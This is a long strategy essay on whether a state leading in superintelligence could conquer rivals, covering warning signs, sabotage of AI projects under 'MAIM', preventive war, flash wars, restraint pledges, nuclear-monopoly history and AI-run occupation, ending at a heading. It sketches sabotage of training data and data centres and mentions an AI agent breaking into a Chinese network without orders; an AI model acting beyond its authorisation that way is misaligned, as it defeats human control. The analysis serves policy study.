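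A project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that rivals could track its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. A halt in published research can also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

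These signs could show that a state was close to superintelligence without showing whether it meant to attack anyone. A missile launcher, for example, looks the same after its crew loads better targeting software. A purely digital attack might therefore come with no warning. But conquest requires troops or machines on the ground, and moving them usually takes weeks. The United States spent 30 days moving forces into place before it attacked Iran, even though it did not plan to occupy the country.

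An attacker can make troop movements look routine. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before its attack in October 1973. Israel had raised its readiness that spring, but no attack came, and its leaders were slower to react in the autumn.

False alarms are common because attacks are rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is preparing to attack, and that warning signs appear nine times out of ten when it is preparing and one time out of ten when it is not. A government that sees the signs should estimate the chance of an attack at about 16 percent. That is alarming, but a government that mobilised every time would be wrong about five times out of six.

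Changes in AI capability may be the hardest sign to interpret. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a policy exercise in which players considered what would happen if China reached AGI before any American company. They wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether this gave China a lasting advantage. Their own view of that advantage affected how seriously they considered responses that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

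### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

The United States saw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine coming almost four months ahead. In early November 2021 President Biden sent the director of the CIA to Moscow to tell Russian leaders that Washington knew what they were preparing. A month later the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had found Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly as soon as early 2022. Commercial satellite companies published pictures of the Russian camps. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to invade, and Russia attacked six days later.

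Many governments still did not believe that Russia would invade Ukraine. French intelligence correctly judged that an invasion would badly damage Russia, but wrongly concluded that Putin would therefore choose another option. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the war began and had to leave by road. In January 2022, President Zelensky publicly asked for calm because he worried that panic would wreck the economy. Ukraine called up reservists only in the last days before the attack and ordered a general mobilisation after it had started.

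The warnings did help. Britain and the United States sent thousands of anti-tank missiles, Western governments prepared sanctions, and Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and air defences shortly before Russian missiles hit their bases. But even with good intelligence, Western governments were not willing to fight for Ukraine. Biden had already ruled out sending American troops in December, and the threat of sanctions did not stop Putin.

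The French mistake is especially relevant to AI. Fearon and Weisiger may be right that a rapid conquest of a major power would fail, but a leader who disagrees could still attempt it. A government that assumes its rivals will recognise a bad plan may ignore good evidence that they are carrying it out. Allies would probably find warnings of a software-based attack even harder to believe, because officials would have no pictures of tank columns to show them.

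### How quickly states can respond

Within minutes, a state can fire missiles already on alert, switch on air defences and disconnect its networks, but only if crews are on duty and someone has the authority to act. Over the following hours and days it can send submarines to sea, spread aircraft among more airfields, move leaders to separate places and call up reserves. Allies can deliver weapons from their stocks within weeks, as they did for Ukraine.

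With several months' notice, a state can move headquarters and supplies out of a few vulnerable places, build decoys, buy large numbers of drones, and start catching up in AI by copying the leader. It can also look for allies, though formal alliances take time. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO less than three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, but Finland's accession took about 11 months from its application and Sweden's took almost 22.

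New strategic weapons take years to build. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) compares defence planning to two clocks, one for weapons programmes and one for scientific progress. Planners could once assume that the two ran at roughly the same speed. The paper comes from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and its main example is the Columbia class, the next generation of American missile submarines. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. The 11 years planned for building the first submarine are almost 19 times as long as a seven-month lead in AI.

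Scientific progress can also speed up suddenly. In a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the hardest ones rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. Generous and colleagues calculate that at this pace, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached a few years later. An analyst in 2015 would have had no good reason to predict that jump, and analysts may likewise have no good reason to predict a new way to detect submarines before it appears.

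Slow construction also limits the attacker, which cannot build a fleet or thousands of interceptors in a few months. And the United States does not need the first Columbia-class submarine to retaliate, because it already has 14 older missile submarines. The most worrying case is one in which an attacker can find a weakness with software but the defender can fix it only with new hardware. For example, if an attacker used AI to work out how to detect submarines with sensors already in the sea, a quieter submarine would arrive many years too late.

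Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing systems would be enough. They favour preparing many different ways to strike back, including weapons the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy. They admit that this could set off a destabilising arms race.

### Sabotaging the leader's AI

A rival that cannot strengthen its defences in time might try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in a standoff because of this, with no treaty needed to create it. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state nearing superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it loses control of the AI or keeps it, so the rivals will disable the project before it is finished. Since every great power can do this to the others, none should expect a bid for dominance to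 succeed.

They describe an escalation ladder with five kinds of action:

1. Spies read developers' messages and learn where the important computers are.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the buildings.
5. The attacker widens the conflict or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

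The second step is unusually easy to disguise because the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a company might mistake sabotage for bad luck. Protecting a project is much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get into the data centre.

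To keep this standoff stable, governments would need to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that a cyberattack on a data centre did not look like the start of a war. They should also put data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspectors could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI inspectors might eventually check a facility's code and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets.

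Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, gives the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He does not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, since superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, and intelligence about a rival's progress will be unreliable. The side that got there first might be able to block the other's attack. Meanwhile, both would watch each other with growing paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

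Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

The objection that there are hundreds of targets is strong against an industry spread over a continent, but weaker if a government puts its most advanced work in one desert compound. Secret sabotage also needs no missiles. But sabotage that looks like bad luck cannot deter anyone, because the victim does not know that a rival has punished it. Sabotage also only delays the leader. If the leader is seven months ahead and loses four, it is still three months ahead, and the rival has to repeat the sabotage against more careful guards.

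The history of nuclear weapons suggests that trying to delay a rival's programme can backfire. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear programme and hid it much better, and it was making serious progress by the time of the Gulf War. In the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and no war followed.

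Sabotage could also help a would-be conqueror. A state with a seven-month lead that needs two years to build its new forces would have enough time if it could delay its rival's AI by another 17 months. The methods that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to prevent dominance could therefore make it easier to achieve, unless the weaker side can sabotage just as effectively.

### When leaders would attack a rival's AI programme

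*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that preventive war over AI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it in the attack, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast.

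A later version of the study names four variables, which Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- how much they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The risk of an early strike is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. The risk is lower if AI spreads gradually through economies and armies, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up.

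This invented example shows how these variables interact. State B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that state A's AI will let A conquer B, and a 60 percent chance that A would then do so, which makes the chance of conquest 30 percent. B counts conquest as a loss of 50 and nuclear war as a loss of 100, so waiting means an average loss of 15. Bombing A's data centres would end the danger but carry a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, an average loss of 10, so B attacks. If the bombing would remove only half the danger, B's average loss from attacking would be about 17, and it would do better to wait. B would also wait if it thought A only 20 percent likely to use its power for conquest, because the average loss from waiting would then be 5.

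Katzke and Futerman argue that racing for superintelligence invites this kind of attack. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. Those states would have options between surrender and all-out nuclear war, since they might hope that an attack with hackers or conventional missiles would stay limited. In a wargame Katzke and Futerman cite, states that had fallen behind regularly attacked the leader.

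On this view a state could race safely only under one of three conditions, and each undermines the case for racing:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and there would be no race to win.
- It might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that size.
- Its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

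Better security does not solve the problem either. If China can steal the American models, it keeps up, and the United States gains little from racing. If China cannot steal them, it has more reason to attack. Tight security also means concentrating the work at fewer sites, which makes those sites better targets.

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could agree not to race, because each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The threshold is low because they put a low value on winning alone. If a state valued winning alone at 9.5, it would need to see more than a two-in-three chance that the other would hold back. If it valued winning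 alone above 10, it would race whatever the other did. Aschenbrenner, who thinks the leading state could use its advantage to enforce safety rules, would presumably value winning alone at much more than 2.

Any agreement would need a way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so intertwined that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. The evidence so far supports them, since the companies that build the most capable AI also sell it to the public. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks.

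### How fear could start a war

In the example above, state B attacks because it believes there is a 50 percent chance that AI will make conquest possible. If the true chance is zero, B has started an unnecessary war. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Academic research that disproves the case for rapid conquest removes this danger only if presidents and generals accept it.

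Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missile silos, which makes it more likely that both sides will expect to win a war. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its networks.

Fearon draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same uncertainty. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he writes that starting any complicated military operation looks riskier if nobody can be sure that their own systems will work. Doubt about one's own forces probably discourages a planned conquest, but a leader who thinks an enemy is about to disable those forces may use them while they still work.

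Deliberate preventive war still faces major obstacles. Rendall and colleagues note that many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction, that bombing might not end a rival's programme, and that attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing is hard to imagine. They think that could change if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States has risked nuclear war over a rival's weapons before, when the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba in 1962. Taiwan adds to the danger because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis over the island would also involve AI.

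Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes another route in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues: a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before people understand what is happening. One side's system might misclassify a stray drone as the start of an attack and jam the other side's radars. The other side's system might then classify the jamming as preparation for an air raid and fire at the jammers before a duty officer had finished reading the first alert.

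The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A five-second automatic pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Armies have no shared exchange that can pause both sides, and Brundage thinks hotlines would be too slow unless governments prepare them for this purpose.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume, sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But that evidence comes from wars in which people had time to decide. A flash war would first require governments to let machines fire without human approval, and leaders could still stop fighting after the first exchange. The greater risk may be that they would choose to keep fighting because the first exchange had destroyed something valuable or convinced them that the attack was deliberate.

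People disagree about whether faster AI progress would increase these dangers. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else has is the most dangerous, so reaching AGI quickly and openly might be safer. Chip tracking and data centres' energy use could help states show what they are doing without admitting inspectors. Brundage replies, in effect, that competition makes companies cut corners and that the strategic situation could change within weeks. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage soon has a strong reason to hide its progress.

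### Promises of restraint

The leading state could try to convince its rivals that it would not use its advantage to conquer them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this and finds two main difficulties. First, a country that would face serious consequences for breaking a promise today may face almost none once it is vastly stronger. Second, even if its present leaders are sincere, power may change them, or their successors may not be sincere.

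Making a large sacrifice does not prove good intentions either. An aggressive government that thinks it could gain 100 by conquest will give up 10 to look peaceful until it is ready. Public promises may also fail to reassure rivals, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary. Patell and Guest see more potential in placing valuable assets in escrow, so that the United States would lose them if it attacked and get them back if it did not. But the assets would have to be worth more than the conquest, and nobody has tried anything like this.

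A stronger approach would be to make conquest impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to help with it. Developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who has the model can often retrain it cheaply to remove the refusals. Rivals would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret second system. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Chips that enforce such restrictions might take several years to develop.

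Patell and Guest nevertheless think restraint could work, because rivals do not need complete reassurance. They may already doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one for conquest. In the earlier example, State B attacks if it thinks A is 60 percent likely to use its power for conquest, but waits if A's promises bring that below 40 percent. The promises also only need to last until the rival catches up or finds some other protection. But they are least convincing when the leader's advantage is largest, which is also when the rival most needs reassurance.

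### Protection, punishment and reward

Mueller sorts the ways to deter an attack on a country's AI into three groups. The country can protect its AI so well that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology.

Protection works whether or not the rival believes any promises, but the country has to pay for it in advance, and the attacker can target whatever is left unprotected. If an attack takes very few resources, a rival may also try it despite poor odds, as with many cyberattacks. Threats cost less because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But a threat to punish secret sabotage will not deter it if the victim cannot tell who did it. Mueller therefore considers the ability to trace attacks useful under any strategy. Rewards are hard to make credible for much the same reasons as promises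 of restraint.

Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, because that frightens rivals. Companies trying to attract investors have the opposite incentive. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that although governments need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, the leaders who take it most seriously may also be the most willing to attack.

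Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, turn protection into a national strategy. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and then responding, without having to fire first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is similar, but adds formal pledges between rivals not to attack each other's AI programmes, and better intelligence about the other side's progress.

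These proposals conflict with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable so that nobody can safely build a superintelligence alone. Burdette and Demelash, like their RAND colleagues, recommend spreading computing among many well-protected sites to remove the incentive to attack. In the example of states A and B, bombing is worthwhile only if it would remove more than about 63 percent of the danger. Dispersal could therefore prevent that war, but it would also take away B's last chance to stop A.

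The conflict is less serious for other kinds of protection. If B has well-hidden nuclear weapons, separate military networks and troops that can act without headquarters, it has less reason to fear A's AI. These measures protect B without making A's AI project easier to attack, and they can work even if every promise turns out to be false. Their main weakness is that they take time to put in place. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive gradually and unevenly, but if he is wrong, a state may still be dispersing its headquarters when it needs the protection.

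### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these dangers. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

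An incident channel could be most useful when one side needs to explain something that looks hostile. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship. A similar message could explain that an AI agent had broken into a Chinese network without orders, but it would help only if China believed it.

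The channel works only if both sides answer calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if both sides used the channel, it would probably be too slow for the first minutes of a flash war, though it might help them stop before a second round. It could do little about a planned conquest, because the attacker could use it to claim that its preparations were an exercise. Patell and Guest treat diplomacy mainly as a way to negotiate stronger commitments and to learn whether the other side believes them. For China and the United States, the next such commitment would be to put in writing what Bessent described and agree on how to check it.

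## From military victory to control

An attacker that wins the fighting still has to make the defeated country obey. Destroying an army does not always produce a surrender. In 1991 the American-led coalition broke Iraq's army, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, while American aircraft patrolled Iraq's skies and inspectors searched for weapons. When Japan surrendered in 1945, it still had several million soldiers under arms, and nearly all of them stopped fighting because the emperor told them to. In 2003 American troops reached Baghdad in three weeks, but no Iraqi government remained to surrender, so the Americans had to govern the country themselves.

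The easiest way to control a country is usually through its own government, which is one reason the United States left Japan's emperor on his throne after the Second World War. An opening strike that kills the leaders and cuts their communications makes this harder, because the attacker may find nobody able to order the provinces to stop fighting, as happened in Iran after February 2026.

A rational attacker has to account for the burden of control when deciding whether to attack. Suppose the attacker would gain 1 from conquest, lose 100 from retaliation, and gain nothing from making demands. Under the break-even rule, it can accept a retaliation risk of up to 1 percent. If governing the country uses up 0.6 of the gain, the limit falls to 0.4 percent. If governing uses up more than the whole gain, the attack makes no sense even against an enemy that cannot retaliate. An attacker that only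 wants to disarm a rival could leave afterwards, but it would then have to keep checking that the rival does not rearm.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too. This made the United States a declining state in Powell's sense. Its situation is the closest historical case to the choice that a country with a temporary lead in AI might face.

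The monopoly was weaker than it looked. The table compares the size of the stockpile, taken from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, with the roughly 400 bombs the armed forces were thought to need, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

| Year | American bombs | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
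| 1945 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 1946 | 9 | 2% |
| 1947 | 13 | 3% |
| 1948 | 50 | 13% |
| 1949 (first Soviet test) | 170 | 43% |
| 1950 | 299 | 75% |
| 1951 | 438 | 110% |

When President Truman learned the true state of the nuclear stockpile in 1947, someone in the room recalled that he "looked grim and gray". The historian David Rosenberg found that the bombs of that period were stored in parts and that a team needed about two days to assemble one. The United States did not pass 400 bombs until two years after it lost its nuclear monopoly.

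American production of atomic bombs was slow because materials were scarce and the work was laborious, as Norris, Cochran and Arkin explain in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*. In the spring of 1948, American scientists tested a new core design that got 75 percent more explosive power from the same material. The first mass-produced bomb entered production in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test. So the United States took about as long to turn its lead into a mass-produced weapon as the lead lasted. Secrecy hid this weakness for decades. Even in the 1980s, Norris and colleagues put the 1950 stockpile at 700, more than twice the figure the government later released.

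The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than expected. Experts had predicted a Soviet bomb around 1952, according to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* (1999). A president who had planned to attack in 1951, once he had enough bombs, would have found that the Soviet Union already had a few. The United States still kept a large advantage for several more years.

Some Americans wanted to use that advantage. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, reasoned that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first is self-defence (Gentile, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, 2000). In 1947 the official board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the country prepare to strike before an enemy could seriously damage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked those paragraphs for Truman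 and did not argue against them. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the air force removed him from his post. Preventive war never became official policy, and Truman rejected the idea in his memoirs.

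Others preferred an ultimatum. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study the Pentagon has released, attributes the argument for preventive war to Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, among others. Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* shows that Russell's position was more conditional. Russell wanted the United States to lead a confederation with control over atomic weapons, and to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it would not join. He hoped it would give in, but wrote in October 1945 that if it still refused after time to think, a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find". Blitz is right that this differs from demanding an immediate attack, but the threat could work only if the United States was prepared to carry it out, and it had two bombs that year.

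### What the bombs could have achieved

The most careful official estimate came in May 1949 from Harmon, Rice and colleagues, a committee of two officers each from the army, navy and air force. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, they examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days if the Soviet Union started a war. They estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry and kill as many as 2.7 million people if every bomb reached its target, which was a generous assumption.

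The bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Harmon's committee expected it to confirm Soviet propaganda in the eyes of most people and increase their will to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though fuel shortages would slow them later. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but regarded the judgments about morale as informed opinion.

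Japan had surrendered within days of two atomic bombs, but it had already lost most of its navy and merchant fleet, and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had recently won a war in which about 27 million of its people died, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths.

Harmon and colleagues still wanted more bombs, and thought that using them early would help the other forces win with far fewer casualties. American planners had assumed much the same since 1946. Gentile reports that their first plan for war with the Soviet Union, called Pincher, included mobilising for an invasion, though they hoped that bombing might make one unnecessary.

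The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, written in April 1950 by officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department, compared a deliberate war with three other policies. The officials too expected that atomic attack alone would not make Soviet leaders surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. They thought a surprise attack would trouble many Americans and even more of their allies, which would make it harder to build a stable order after the war. If the United States instead launched a surprise attack after years of Soviet occupation of Europe and Asia, they wrote, it would face "appalling tasks" in restoring order even if the attack succeeded.

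They also wrote that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into an agreement, which ruled out Russell's approach. But they accepted striking first if a Soviet attack was under way or about to begin. In the terms used here, they rejected preventive war and allowed preemptive war.

Nitze's group had a reason to make war look unattractive, because it wanted a huge military build-up instead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the paper was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. Harmon's committee provides better evidence, because it favoured the bomb but still doubted that bombing alone would win.

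### How far the comparison with AI holds

The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a state can invent a technology that looks decisive and still lack the forces to exploit it before others catch up. It also shows that a government can badly misjudge how long its lead will last. It was an easier case than a war between today's major powers, because the Soviet Union could not then destroy any American cities.

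The comparison between the atomic bomb and superintelligence is weaker when it comes to control. An atomic bomb could destroy a city but could not police one, run its railways or build more bombs. Superintelligence might be able to direct all of that work, and might also shorten the time needed to turn military victory into control.

American restraint is also only one case. A shortage of bombs does not fully explain it, because the United States had 1,169 in 1953, many times the Soviet total, and still did not attack. A dictator with the same arsenal and less concern about deaths, allies or public opinion might have attacked.

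### The political limits

Weisiger points to the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq, and thinks AGI might even worsen the political obstacles to conquest. The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, after 20 years of war. In Iraq, the occupiers dissolved the army, which left hundreds of thousands of trained men without pay, and an insurgency soon followed.

Occupation takes many people. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), the RAND analyst James Quinlivan found that governments facing serious unrest, such as the British in Malaya and Northern Ireland, had needed about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. The table applies his ratio to other places.

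| Country | Population | Soldiers and police needed |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 23 million | 460,000 |
| Iraq in 2003 | 25 million | 500,000 |
| Ukraine in 2022 | 41 million | 820,000 |
| United States | 340 million | 6.8 million |
| China | 1.4 billion | 28 million |

The United States usually had about 150,000 troops in Iraq, and Russia massed fewer than 200,000 to invade Ukraine. The ratio of troops to population is a rule of thumb, and an occupier needs far fewer troops if the population accepts defeat. Even so, no existing army could occupy China if many of its people resisted.

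Weisiger doubts that AI could persuade people instead, because no message, however well written, can make them act against their core interests. People who know the enemy has such a machine may also dismiss anything that favours the enemy as propaganda, and resist harder. In March 2022 hackers spread a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. It was crude, Zelensky quickly denied it, and it had no visible effect. A perfect fake might work for a few hours, but only if the real leader were dead or silent.

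Weisiger adds that even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not help a country win its everyday disputes. The Soviet blockade of West Berlin supports his claim, since it began in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb.

Iraq and Afghanistan are weaker evidence about a ruthless conqueror because the United States wanted elected governments that could survive without its support, which is much harder to achieve than obedience. The Soviet Union wanted obedience in Eastern Europe and got it for four decades, largely through local communist parties. But brutality is not always enough. Soviet forces used far more violence against Afghan civilians than American forces later did, and they also left without winning.

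### Machines as an occupying force

The best reply to Weisiger is that AI could do the work that past occupiers needed soldiers and collaborators to do. Cameras, phone records and payment data could show where everyone goes and whom they meet. Robots could guard roads and make arrests. They would not desert, take bribes or refuse to fire on a crowd, and voters at home would not mourn them.

China's Xinjiang region gives some idea of what surveillance can do. The authorities there combined cameras, checkpoints and police databases with the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims, and open resistance almost disappeared. This also required many staff. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 advertisements for police and security jobs in roughly a year, in a region of about 25 million people. China had governed Xinjiang for decades and already had an administration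 there, whereas a state that had just invaded a country would have to build one.

Better AI could make surveillance much more selective. Suppose 20,000 insurgents live among 20 million people, and a system flags 99 percent of the insurgents but also 1 percent of everyone else. That would be about 20,000 insurgents and 200,000 innocent people. Arresting them all would probably create more insurgents than it removed. If the system flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, wrongful arrests would fall to about 2,000, and about nine out of ten people arrested would be insurgents.

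Robots could also lower the cost of occupation. American officials estimated in 2009 that keeping one soldier in Afghanistan for a year cost about $1 million. At that price, the 460,000 people in the table for Taiwan would cost $460 billion a year, more than half the island's output. If a robot could replace each of them for $50,000 a year, the bill would be $23 billion. China would still save money, but less than these figures suggest, because a Chinese soldier costs much less than an American one.

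Insurgents could use AI too, running open-weight models on hidden computers, building cheap drones and looking for flaws in the robots' software. A single flaw could disable the whole occupying force, which is not true of human soldiers. Timing is a bigger problem for a rapid conquest. On Binder's estimates, robots would still be scarce just after AGI arrived, so a state that attacked during a seven-month lead would at first have to hold its conquest mainly with people. If the state held on through those first years, occupation might become steadily cheaper.

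### What a conqueror can take

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from modern industrial societies. The occupations he studied included Germany's in Western Europe, Japan's in north-east Asia and the Soviet Union's in Eastern Europe. Industrial societies produce far more than people need to survive, and their citizens depend on wages and rations that an occupier can withhold. Each person also gains little by resisting alone.

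Occupied France is the most striking example. The economic historians Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White calculated that its payments to Germany equalled more than a third of French output in 1941 and over half in 1943. Historians usually count about 3,000 German police there in 1942, supported by garrison troops, alongside about 100,000 French police. French collaboration let Germany hold the country with far fewer troops and police of its own than Quinlivan's ratio implies.

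Stephen Brooks argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that it has become harder to profit from conquering the most advanced economies. Companies now spread production across many countries, so a conqueror captures only part of the supply chain. Foreign investors leave, skilled workers flee or do the minimum, and few people invent things for an occupier.

Brooks's argument fits Taiwan's chip factories well, because they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. In 2022 Mark Liu, then chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, said that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the dependence is real. Liberman's cases come mostly from a time when a country could produce steel or coal largely by itself, so Brooks's argument is the better guide to Taiwan today, though it applies much less to oilfields and mines.

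A government might conquer a rival mainly to stop it from ever building superintelligence, even if the occupation lost money. But winning can make the winner less safe. Military Strategy Magazine calls this a paradox of preventive war and illustrates it with the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck. Germany beat France in 1871 and annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, and a hostile France later allied with Russia. If a state conquered a major power with AI, every other government would have to consider whether it was next, and those able to build nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to do so.

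### If machines do the work

Brooks's argument depends on conquerors needing people's cooperation. An engineer can pretend not to understand a problem, and miners can strike. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923, workers stopped digging coal and running trains, and for months the occupiers got less coal than Germany had been delivering before. Conquerors with advanced AI could use software and robots instead of local engineers and miners. They might also be able to replace foreign suppliers, although building the factories would take time.

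This does not make every conquest more profitable. If a state can build robots that produce 100 a year on its own land, it gains nothing by building the same robots on someone else's. It gains from conquest the land, energy and minerals it would otherwise have to buy or do without. The World Bank estimates that income from natural resources is only a few percent of world output today. If a state can buy a neighbour's minerals for 5 a year and an occupation would cost 8, it should keep buying.

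A fast-growing automated economy could reverse that calculation. If demand for minerals raised the price tenfold, the state would save 50 a year by seizing them, while robots might cut the cost of occupation below 8. But the neighbour could spend its new income on defence, and the stronger state might find enough sunlight and metal in its own territory. Even so, the most tempting targets would shift from rich industrial countries towards places with plenty of resources and few people to control.

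The people living there would lose much of their protection, because an occupier who needs workers has a reason to feed them and keep them reasonably healthy. Conquerors who wanted land more than labour, such as the settlers who took much of North America and Australia, often drove out or killed the people already living there. Weisiger's political limits apply to a conqueror who needs a population to accept its rule. They would restrain a state much less if it wanted only the mines and had machines to work and guard them.

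## Knowing beforehand whether the attack would work

A leader has to decide whether to attack before knowing the outcome, so the decision depends on an estimated chance of success, which may be far from the real one. Suppose a successful conquest is worth 1 to the attacker, a failed one is worth -4, and not attacking is worth 0. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 80 percent. A leader who believes the chance is 90 percent will attack even if it is really 50 percent, and one who believes it is 60 percent will not attack even if it is really 90 percent.

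### The chance that all six steps succeed

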